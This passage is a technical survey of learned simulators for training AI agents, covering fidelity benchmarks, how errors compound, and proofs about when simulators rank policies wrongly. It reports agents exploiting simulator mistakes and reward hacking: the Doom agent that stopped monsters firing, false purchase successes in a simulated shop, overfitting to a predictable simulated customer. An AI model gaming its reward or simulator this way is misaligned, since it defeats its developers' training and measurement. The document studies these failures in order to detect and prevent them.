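The figure is low partly because the measure treats "The fridge is open" and "You open the fridge" as a mismatch, even though they describe the same result. The same model scored 79.2% on StableToolBench when F1 was calculated over individual words.

Word overlap has the opposite problem, because it gives a crucial word no more weight than any other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, showed this by damaging descriptions of an environment in two ways. In one version they removed items that did not affect the agent's next action. In the other they removed the item that the agent was about to use. A good measure should give the first version the higher score:

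| Measure | Irrelevant items removed | Needed item removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement between the agent's actions | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of the agent's action | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Only the two measures based on the agent's behaviour ranked the two versions correctly. Exact match gave both zero. The other three scored the page that would have stopped the agent higher, because removing one product changes less text than removing several. The judge was given only the text, which didn't show which product mattered.

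### Scoring against the real response

A judge model works better when it is given the real response and clear rules for comparing it with the prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses this approach in AgentWorldBench, a test with 2,170 predictions across the simulator's seven kinds of environment. The team recorded how real environments responded as five strong agents attempted tasks from nine existing benchmarks. A simulator must predict selected responses, and the judge scores each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, the same five criteria that the team used as a reward in training. The final score is the average, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

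As in training, content that follows from the session has to match exactly, while times and process numbers only have to be plausible. The judge also accepts any plausible value for details that were set before the session began, such as the exact version of an installed program.

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.7, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.8. The model that the larger Qwen-AgentWorld was built from scored 54.7 before simulator training. Search was the hardest environment because search results depend on web pages that keep changing. The best score there was 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering and 70.1 for software tools.

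The Qwen Team's simulator's small lead over GPT-5.4 means little, because training on these criteria gave the simulator an advantage that the other companies' models lacked. Its four-point gain over the model it was trained from is more informative, although that too may partly reflect learning to produce what such judges score highly.

The team also checked whether the choice of judge mattered. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of judges, where 1 means identical rankings. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest. The agreement is good evidence that the large differences between simulators are real, but it doesn't establish the order of three models that are within a point of each other. All three judges could also miss the same kind of error.

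### Telling real from simulated

Xiao and colleagues built WebWorld-Bench to test simulators of websites, using two scores from a judge model. For the *Factuality Score*, the judge compares the predicted page with the real one and gives 1 if the main effect of the action is clearly present, 0.7 if it is mostly present, 0.4 if it is largely wrong and 0 if it is missing. The test has nine parts, including long sessions, small changes such as opening a menu, work across several browser tabs, and pages in four formats other than the accessibility tree. The largest WebWorld model averaged 71.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.1's 71.3%. WebWorld had an advantage because the test sessions came from the same collection process as its training data, though not from the same recordings.

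The judge is instructed to ignore minor differences. If clicking "Economy" puts an economy ticket in the basket, the prediction can score 1 even if the number of free seats has jumped from 12 to 40. The seat count may not matter at that step, but three pages later it could determine whether a family of four can travel together.

For the *Web Turing Score*, a judge sees a real page and a simulated one and has to pick the real one. The score is how often the judge picks the simulated page, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best average as a simulator, 47.4%. Scores depend heavily on the judge; for example, WebWorld's smallest model scored 42.2% with GPT-4o as the judge and 31.7% with Claude Opus 4.1.

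A simulator can also fool the judge with a wrong answer. In the part of the test where models describe a page change in words, the judge mistook Claude Opus 4.1's description for the real one 63.0% of the time, yet the model's Factuality Score was only 29.4%. People who compared the simulated Doom with the real game had a similar problem.

The Qwen Team used the real-or-simulated test to choose a judge for AgentWorldBench. It compared how often candidate models could identify the real response, reasoning that a model good at this must notice small errors. GPT-5.2 did best, so the team chose it.

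### How errors add up

These tests score one prediction at a time, each made from a real history, so they don't measure the errors that build up when a simulator predicts from its own earlier outputs.

Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the full-page predictions of DynaWeb's simulator on four points: whether the simulator understood the action, whether its reasoning about cause and effect was sound, whether the resulting page was right, and whether it had invented anything. The average score was 3.4 out of 4, but about 12% of these predictions were completely wrong. Full-page predictions made up 36% of the data, and the error rate for the remaining, smaller changes was about 3%.

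The overall share of wrong predictions is then roughly

0.64 × 3% + 0.36 × 12% = 6.2%

If each step has a 6.2% chance of producing a wrong page, the share of rollouts with no wrong page after n steps is (1 − 0.062)ⁿ, which is about 72% after five steps and 28% after twenty. More than two thirds of the errors come from loading new pages, so a task that stays on one form should have fewer errors than one that moves around a site.

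This calculation is only an illustration. It mixes two standards, since the 3% includes any description that failed to match and the 12% includes only complete failures. It also assumes that errors are independent. If errors are concentrated on certain sites, more rollouts avoid them. For example, if half the sites cause no errors and the other half cause errors at twice the average rate, about 76% of five-step rollouts would be error-free. About 53% of twenty-step rollouts would be too, nearly all of them on the sites that cause no errors. In both cases, longer rollouts are more likely to contain an error, which fits the finding that DynaWeb's agents learned best from four or five imagined steps.

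### Replaying whole sessions

Li and colleagues measured the effect on whole sessions directly. An agent attempts a task in the simulator, and a program then repeats the same actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent in the real environment

The table gives averages for seven agents, with the exact-match scores for comparison:

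| Environment | Exact match | Success in the real environment | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld scored lower than WebShop on exact match, but its simulator was much more reliable over whole sessions. Many of its mismatches were probably harmless differences in wording. WebShop's simulator had to invent search results, and an agent that picks an invented product can't buy it in the real shop. When the simulated sessions began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio on WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

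Replay can be too strict a test of a training environment. It repeats the recorded clicks whatever happens, whereas an agent would notice that a product was missing and choose another. Practice on a product that the simulator invented could still teach the agent to check the size and colour before paying.

The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. In SciWorld, it was 1.07 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues had trained the simulator on sessions recorded with GPT-4o, and they suggest that weaker agents take actions unlike those in the recordings. In a smaller experiment, they trained one simulator on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. With the second simulator, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

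In AgentWorldBench, strong agents took all the actions. An agent in training makes many clumsy moves, especially early on, so a simulator's score on this benchmark may overstate how well it responds to those moves.

Another weakness of the consistency ratio is that it compares only totals. Huang and colleagues tested the agent Qwen3-8B on 200 WebShop tasks. It completed 29 in the real shop, and 24 of its sessions from the simulator succeeded on replay, for a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were in both groups. The researchers therefore prefer a *pairwise* ratio, the share of tasks completed in reality that also succeed on replay. Here it was 10/29, or 0.34. They had turned off randomness in the agent's choices, so that is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

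### Whether the agent acts the same way

Huang and colleagues also proposed a measure for single steps that looks at the agent instead of the page. A simulator is faithful in their sense if the agent would choose each possible action with the same probability after the predicted page as after the real one. Checking every possible action is impractical, so they check only the one that an expert took next in the recording. A separate language model, which they call the reference agent, estimates how likely that action is after each page:

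score = exp(−|L(predicted page) − L(real page)|)

L is the logarithm of the action's probability, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the expert clicked on a blue shirt, and L is −0.2 after the real page. If the predicted page leaves out the shirt, L might fall to −1.6, and the score would be exp(−1.4) = 0.25. If the predicted page leaves out only some hats and L is −0.3, the score is 0.90. Making the right choice more obvious than it was on the real page also lowers the score, because the formula uses the absolute difference between the two values of L.

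They call this measure Behavior Consistency Reward, or BehR, and used it to further train Word2World's simulators with GRPO. On WebShop, exact match rose only from 79.1% to 79.2%, but the number of Qwen3-8B's 29 real successes that survived replay rose from 10 to 14. Across two environments, two simulator models and four agents, the pairwise ratio improved in 13 of 16 comparisons and stayed the same in three. A version trained to maximize word overlap did worse than the original simulator for some agents.

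Four extra tasks is a small gain, and the team trained each simulator only once. The result also depends on the reference agent, which was Qwen3-8B itself. Qwen3-8B's total was 11 instead of 14 with Llama 3.1 as the reference, and still 10 with Ministral. Under this measure, a page with a wrong fare can also get full marks if the error doesn't change the expert's next click.

Another way to compare behaviour is to test many agents in both environments and check whether they rank in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the original WebShop simulator and 0.85 for TextWorld. Scores in the simulator can still be inflated, and weak agents had the most false successes. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest agent shown, completed 85 of 200 tasks in the simulated TextWorld and none in the real one. Training the simulator with BehR cut these false successes to 19. Inflated scores may do no harm when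 the goal is only to find the better of two agents, but in training, each false success rewards an agent for something that doesn't work.

### What no simulator can infer

Some responses depend on facts that are missing from both the session and the training data. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, tested two simulators on 700 short terminal scripts, 100 in each of seven categories. The simulators were the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's CWM, which has 32 billion parameters. Four of the categories involve limits that better training alone can't remove. The table shows how often each simulator predicted the script's exact output:

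| Missing information | Example | Qwen-AgentWorld | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or outside state | Whether the computer has a certain network connection | 5% | 11% |
| Chance | The order in which three parallel programs finish | 31% | 9% |
| Software version | Whether a command accepts a newly added option | 41% | 9% |
| Running time | Whether a calculation finishes within 30 seconds | 48% | 31% |

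The researchers wrote these scripts to be difficult, so the figures show where errors are likely but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

The difficulty of predicting running time is partly theoretical, because no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). But the simulators did far worse than theory requires. In tests by Imgrund and colleagues, both simulators underestimated running time in 95% of cases, often predicting less than a second for programs that ran for tens of minutes.

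Newer training data doesn't fully solve the version problem. In one example, both simulators had learned about an option recently added to a command that reports file sizes, and they predicted that it would work. The test computer had an older version of the command, which rejected the option. The simulator's prompt has to include the installed version and other hidden facts, such as the fares and free seats stored on a railway's servers.

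When programs run in parallel, the order in which they finish can vary by chance. An agent can learn from any order that could really occur, so a simulator does no harm if its prediction differs from one real run. But if the simulator always predicts the same order, the agent could learn to rely on it. Qwen-AgentWorld often predicted that parallel programs would finish in the order in which the script listed them.

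Tests of single predictions are poor at detecting when a simulator leaves out rare results. If a railway's payment service fails once in 50 attempts, a simulator in which payment always succeeds would be right 98% of the time, but an agent trained in it would never practise recovering from a failed payment. To find the omission, researchers would have to repeat the same step many times in both the simulator and the real system and compare how often each result occurs.

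Two simulators show signs of a bias towards predicting success. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, for 97% of the scripts that finished normally. It was right for only 31% of those that ended in an error, although there were just 13 of them. Xiao and colleagues noticed the same tendency in WebWorld.

### Do better scores mean better agents?

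Fidelity scores give some indication of how much a simulator will help in training when two simulators imitate the same environment and researchers use them in the same way. The clearest case is the training for the office assistant OpenClaw. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator, which scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, barely helped the agent, while training with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, which scored 58.7, clearly helped. This case compares only two simulators, and nobody seems to have trained the same agent in several simulators with different fidelity scores and compared the gains.

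Smaller differences in fidelity have had little visible effect on agents' success rates. Huang and colleagues let agents look ahead with a simulator before each action on 200 WebShop tasks. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% without a simulator to 24.0% with the original simulator and 25.5% with a more faithful one trained on BehR. GPT-4o's rose from 19.0% to 26.0% and 26.5%. Both agents completed at least 14 more tasks with the original simulator than without one, but switching to the more faithful simulator added only three for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o.

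A simulator with a poor score can still be good enough for a particular job. Li and colleagues trained agents to imitate 1,000 successful sessions from either the simulator or the real environment. Agents trained on simulated sessions did about as well as those trained on real ones on both WebShop and SciWorld, even though WebShop's consistency ratio was much lower. They also had agents use the WebShop simulator to check a purchase before making it, since a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. With up to two checks, all seven agents completed more tasks, and GPT-4-turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3%. The simulator only has to identify bad purchases for these checks, which it can do without having the shop's full catalogue.

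The same simulator can also help or harm an agent depending on the instructions the simulator is given. Practice in the Qwen Team's model lowered an agent's result on Tool Decathlon without control instructions and raised it with them, although the model had a single AgentWorldBench score. The team's largest gain from simulated practice came in web search, where its simulator had its lowest fidelity score. AgentWorldBench measures whether simulated results match those of a real search engine, but the agent had practised in invented worlds, where results only had to agree with that world's facts and leave the agent something to look for.

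## How do agents take advantage of a simulator's mistakes?

An agent can exploit a simulator's mistakes without knowing they are mistakes, because training makes high-scoring actions more likely, including those that score well only because the simulator responded incorrectly. In the best-known case, from 2018, an agent practising in a simulated version of Doom learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting.

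### Monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a Doom level in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The agent practised only on these predictions. Its policy had just 1,088 adjustable numbers, which an evolutionary algorithm improved by trying many variants and moving towards those that survived longest.

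In a learned simulator, "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network" (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In early experiments with a simulated version of Doom, for example, the agent found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in certain ways. These tricks don't work in the real Doom. Unusually, the agent's input included the prediction network's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that caused the network to make errors.

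The prediction network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into choosing one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games each:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
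| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost always produced the most likely outcome, and the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore got a nearly perfect score without using any trick, and it learned nothing about dodging. In the real game, it did no better than random play.

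At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved less predictably, so tricks that relied on the simulator reacting the same way every time became unreliable, while dodging still worked. The extra randomness also made the simulated game harder than the real one, so the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the simulated one. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the agent learned less. Researchers could find the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game.

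### How training finds the errors

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, train agents that do machine-learning research. Their simulator predicts how well an agent's program would score, which saves the time needed to run it. They split each prediction into three parts:

simulated score = real score + bias + noise

Noise in a simulator's scores averages out over many predictions, but bias does not. Training raises the agent's average simulated score, which can happen through an increase in either the real score or the bias.

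Take the shortcut of paying for a train ticket without choosing a tariff. Suppose the simulator always accepts it and the real site never does, while a proper purchase works 80% of the time in both. If s is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, then

simulated success = 0.8 × (1 − s) + s

real success = 0.8 × (1 − s)

| Attempts using the shortcut | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
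| 1% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts, the simulator gives the right verdict 99% of the time and would score very well on an accuracy test. But the shortcut succeeds more reliably in the simulator than the proper purchase does, so training favours it. As training changes the agent, it spends more time in the situations that the simulator gets wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that these situations are usually unlike those in the training recordings.

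Errors that lower the agent's score turn up less often as training continues. If the simulator wrongly rejects a valid purchase, for example, the agent becomes less likely to try it again. The agent may lose a useful skill, but the error doesn't inflate its simulated score.

### Inaccuracy, exploitation and faulty rewards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. In the example above, the simulator ranks the agent that always takes the shortcut above the one that buys tickets properly. Many other errors give an agent nothing to exploit. A simulated railway site might show the wrong colours, or reject every tenth purchase for no reason, without changing which policy does best. The paper also proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable when there are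 enough policies to choose from.

A faulty reward can reverse the ranking even if every simulated page is accurate. Suppose the agent is rewarded for reaching any page with "confirmation" in its title. It could open the confirmation of an old booking and collect the reward, on the real site as well as in the simulator. This is *reward hacking*, and a better simulator would not prevent it. In *model exploitation*, the reward may be for exactly what the researchers want, such as a paid economy ticket, but the simulator is wrong about which actions lead to it.

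When one model predicts the pages and also judges success, as in DreamGym, the same gap in its training can cause both a false confirmation page and a false verdict of success. The verdict is therefore not an independent check on the page. A separate judge helps only if it has information that the simulator lacks. The text of a page can also sway a judge, as the Qwen Team found with predictions that included praise of themselves.

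### False successes in a simulated shop

Few studies have directly measured how agents exploit errors in simulated websites and software. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents in hallucinated environments learn from corrupted rewards, but its benchmark tests single-step predictions, so it can't show whether training leads an agent towards the simulator's errors.

The clearest measurement dates from November 2026. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO in Word2World's simulated WebShop. The simulator also decided whether each purchase met all the requirements. At three points in training, the researchers had the agent make 1,024 attempts at the same set of tasks in the simulator, then repeated its actions in the real WebShop:

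| Training updates | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 8 |
| 60 | 118 | 11 |
| 75 | 131 | 12 |

We would expect this pattern if training selects errors in the agent's favour. Some of the increase may occur because the agent completes more purchases, which gives it more chances of a false success. But between updates 30 and 60, false successes more than tripled, while the agent's success rate in the real shop rose only from 29.5% to 48.5%.

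The agent trained in the simulator still learned to shop, so the damage was much milder than in Doom. After 120 updates, it completed 51.5% of test tasks in the real shop, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained there. After 150 updates, the figures were 56.5% and 63.5%.

To test whether false successes were holding the agent back, Mao and colleagues continued training from update 75 and varied which reward errors they corrected in half of the task groups. In all of these runs, the simulator also based its predictions on what had really happened earlier in the session. At update 150, the agent's real success rate was 45.0% with no rewards corrected, 52.5% with false failures corrected, 60.5% with false successes corrected and 55.0% with both corrected. Correcting both should have worked at least as well as correcting only one, so differences of about five points may be due to chance, but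 the 15.5-point gain from correcting false successes is less likely to be.

If all eight attempts at a task are false successes, GRPO gets no training signal from them because their rewards are equal. Training then stops reinforcing the shortcut, but it doesn't discourage it either.

Most of the simulator's inaccuracies did not affect the reward at all. In another sample of 512 sessions, 456 led to real pages with different clickable options from the simulated ones, yet only 11 verdicts were wrong. (In 194 of these sessions, the simulator had given no final verdict, and the researchers counted them as failures.)

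In some simulators, false failures are more common than false successes. Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and 45 false successes in simulated sessions of the household game ALFWorld, but they examined only one stage of training, so it is unclear whether either number was growing. The office agents of Li, Inan and colleagues did slightly better after practising in a simulator than after practising in the real software, so any exploitation of the simulator's mistakes did not outweigh the benefits of practising in it.

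### Customers who were too predictable

An agent can also exploit a simulated person. In Zeng and colleagues' LOGIGEN environments, real databases record the agent's actions and code checks the result, but a language model plays the customer. The agent might learn to phrase questions in ways that get extra hints from that particular model. The check would not catch this, because the agent still reaches the right final state.

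The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. In one run, the model's temperature was set to 0.1, which made the customer's replies very predictable. In the other, it was set to 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster.

They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. In the retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable customer reached its highest score after about 600 to 700 training steps, then its score fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same agent's score stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

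The comparison is good evidence of overfitting to one simulated customer, since the agent got worse only with a different one. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to draw out hints or favourable replies, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. The researchers recommend using several models to simulate customers and giving the customers more varied personalities, including some who interrupt or make mistakes.

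*MIMESIS* (2026) applies this kind of check more widely by testing trained agents with five different models as the user, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. In a persuasion task, however, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user, so the untrained agent scored zero for reasons unrelated to its ability. Even an agent that does well with several models may not work well with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's work with humans.

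### Exploiting the rules or the simulator?

Strange behaviour can earn a high score even when the simulator has made no error. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write plans for gaining an advantage under simulated regulations. Some of the regulations were real rules from before regulators closed known loopholes. In an airline environment, the model proposed "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight with a connection and leaves at the stopover.

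Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, served as the simulator. It turned each plan into a list of actions, worked out their consequences and calculated a score. The trained model could therefore have been exploiting Gemini's preferences instead of the rules.

To check, the researchers formed 441 pairs of plans that the model had written for the same prompt, one that had earned points and one that had not. They showed the model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right in 53.7% of the 882 answers, barely better than guessing. It chose correctly 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to choose whichever plan it saw first.

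Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not simply exploiting the simulator, but the evidence is weak because a policy can exploit an error without being able to predict the score when asked. The Doom agent, for example, could not answer questions at all. In a more direct check, human reviewers judged Gemini's list of actions a reasonable reading of the plan in 89.8% of 128 judgements, although they did not check the consequences that Gemini predicted.

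The best evidence that the strategies exploit real loopholes rather than simulator errors is that 90.85% of those found under the historical rules matched loopholes that regulators later closed. An error peculiar to the simulator would be unlikely to produce so many matches. Gemini also did the matching, but it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

### Signs to watch

No single sign proves exploitation, because each can have another cause:

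| Sign | Example | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores rise while real scores stall or fall | The ticket shortcut | The real test has harder tasks |
| False successes multiply but false failures don't | The simulated shop of Mao and colleagues | The agent finishes more tasks |
| Scores fall with a different simulator | The customers of Zeng and colleagues | The other simulator is faulty |
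| Rewards rise unusually fast | The predictable customer | The exercise is easier to learn honestly |
| Success depends on odd actions | The vanishing fireballs in Doom | The actions also work in reality |

A growing gap between simulated and real scores is stronger evidence that an agent is exploiting the simulator's mistakes than a gap measured once. Even an agent that has never trained in a simulator can score much higher there than in the real environment, as the smallest agent did in the simulated TextWorld.

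Researchers can track the gap between simulated and real scores throughout training by running a sample of attempts in the real environment. Yang and colleagues do this for about 10% of their task groups, correcting the simulated scores for bias before comparing them with the real ones.

A small sample may miss a new exploit. If 1% of attempts use a shortcut and researchers check eight attempts per update, the chance of seeing it in one update is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, assuming attempts are independent. Over ten updates, the chance is about 55%. Once half of all attempts use the shortcut, a sample of eight will almost certainly include it, but by then the agent has already learned it.

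## Can exploitation be ruled out in principle?

Exploitation cannot be ruled out in general. If a simulator ranks policies even slightly differently from the real environment, it nearly always puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. Proofs can bound the size of these reversals when the simulator's errors are small and the task is short. But the proofs cover idealized problems, and the bounds depend on an error that nobody can yet measure for a real website.

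### How small errors grow

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's score in a simulator can be from its score in the real environment.

The limit depends on two numbers. The first, δ, is the simulator's largest one-step error across all situations and actions. Suppose a click on "Pay" leads to a confirmation page 80% of the time on the real site and 85% in the simulator, and otherwise to an error page. The simulator misplaces 5% of the probability, so the error for that click is 0.05.

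The second is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that discounting works like ending the session with probability 1−γ after each step. The session then lasts 10 steps on average if γ is 0.9, and 100 if γ is 0.99.

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets the rewards right, the lemma is

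difference between real and simulated score ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

The limit grows in proportion to the one-step error and roughly with the square of the effective horizon. A longer task gives the simulator more chances to make an error, and each error can affect more of the rewards that follow.

Lobel and Parr showed that this formula exaggerates. It adds another δ at every step, so with a 5% error it has counted 100% of the probability as wrong after 20 steps, and then it keeps adding. In fact, the simulated and real probabilities still overlap by at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, at that point. Their corrected limit is

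1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ))

| γ | Largest possible score | δ | Original limit on the difference | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The lemma also limits the harm from training in a simulator. The simulator's error could make the best real policy look worse than it is and another policy look better, so the policy that scores best in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the lemma's limit on the error. In the first row of the table, twice the limit is about 1.7 points out of 10.

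Many web tasks give a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, as in the work of Ding and colleagues. A wrong turn can then lose only that reward, so the limit grows with the number of steps rather than its square. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) makes the same point about any task with a fixed maximum total reward.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) proves a version for agents that choose between candidate programs. The error in a predicted result is at most the number of steps times δ, plus any error by the judge. The best candidate stays first if its lead is more than twice that maximum. If the same reasoning applies to web agents, five steps with a δ of 0.01 and a perfect judge could change a success rate by at most 5 percentage points, so a lead of more than 10 points would be safe. With a δ of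 0.05, the lead would have to be more than 50 points.

### When the ranking is reversed

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues call a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order. A very small error in the simulator can cause this.

For example, suppose an agent watches a railway site for returned tickets and earns 1 point for each step that it stays logged in. It can keep the session alive with either of two buttons, "Refresh" or "Extend". On the real site, "Refresh" always works, while "Extend" has a 1% chance of logging the agent out for good. The simulator has the two buttons the wrong way round. With γ at 0.9, the scores are:

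| Policy | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| A: always click "Refresh" | 10 | 9.17 |
| B: always click "Extend" | 9.17 | 10 |

The simulator never misplaces more than 1% of the probability, yet training in it would favour the worse policy. The difference of 0.83 is the largest that the corrected lemma allows.

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives three conditions under which a reversed pair like this must exist. A policy sets the probability of each action in each situation, and the first condition is that the available policies leave room to raise or lower every one of these probabilities slightly. The second is that some policies do better than others in both environments, and the third is that the two rankings are not identical.

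The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its real and simulated scores. Suppose an agent could check the tariff or the date more often before it pays, with these effects on its success rate in percentage points:

| Change to the policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Check the tariff slightly more often | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Check the date slightly more often | +0.1 | +0.2 |
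| Check the tariff less and the date more | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Check the tariff more and the date twice as much more | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The first two rows give the *gradient* of each score, which lists the effect of turning each dial. The two gradients point in different directions, so the agent can trade one dial against the other. The trade in the third row produces a policy that does better in the simulator and worse in reality, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

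Such trades are all ruled out only if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Each score is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients had the same direction throughout even a small region, the simulated and real scores would therefore have to rank all policies in the same order.

This is why considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. The policies within, say, 1% of the best score still include a region in which every action probability can vary, and the theorem applies to any such region, however small. The same is true of policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation.

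A language model can't turn each dial separately, because the same weights affect what it does on every page. The full theorem may not cover the policies it can learn. But the argument from the third row also works for weights. Unless every weight affects the two scores in exactly the same proportion, some small change to the weights will raise one score and lower the other.

Even if a reversed pair exists, training may not find it. Training moves the policy in roughly the direction that raises the simulated score fastest. In this example, that is the change in the fourth row, which also improves the real score. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves that a policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy and the model remains accurate enough. An algorithm based on this idea did about as well as PPO on Atari games, and often better.

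### How faulty rewards differ

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had already defined reward hacking as a reversed ranking of policies. They kept the environment fixed and compared the ranking under the reward the designer wants with the ranking under the reward the agent receives. They proved that reversals are unavoidable whenever the agent's action probabilities can be varied slightly in any direction. The newer theorem includes this result as a special case.

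The two problems differ when an agent can choose from only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but safe reward then always exists, apart from a few degenerate cases. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is unsafe because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

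Simulators have no such guarantee. A designer can raise or lower a reward freely, and each policy's score changes in proportion. A simulator's probabilities must add up to 1, and changing one can affect a policy's score in complicated ways, so the proof for rewards doesn't apply to simulators.

The counterexample from Bhamidipaty and colleagues is harmless, however. On each of two pages, one button earns a point and the other earns nothing. One policy always picks the scoring button, one never does, and one does so only on the first page. Their ranking is the same whichever page follows each click, so every possible simulator ranks them correctly. There is no imperfect but safe simulator here only because no simulator can change the ranking.

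A particular finite set of policies can still be safe. If two policies have real scores of 10 and 8 and the simulator's error is at most 0.83, the first scores at least 9.17 in the simulator and the second at most 8.83, so their order can't change. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open whether there is a general test for finite sets.

### The safe horizon

Both definitions count a reversal of any size. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar criticism. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, so that a reversal counts only if policy A beats B by more than ε in reality and B beats A by more than ε in the simulator.

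For this to happen, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If the corrected simulation lemma keeps every error at or below ε, no such reversal is possible. Solving for the longest effective horizon at which this holds gives the *safe horizon*:

H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, the tolerance equals the most that an agent can earn in one step, and the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

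| Largest one-step error, δ | Safe horizon when ε = 1 | Matching γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 steps | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2 steps | 0.50 |

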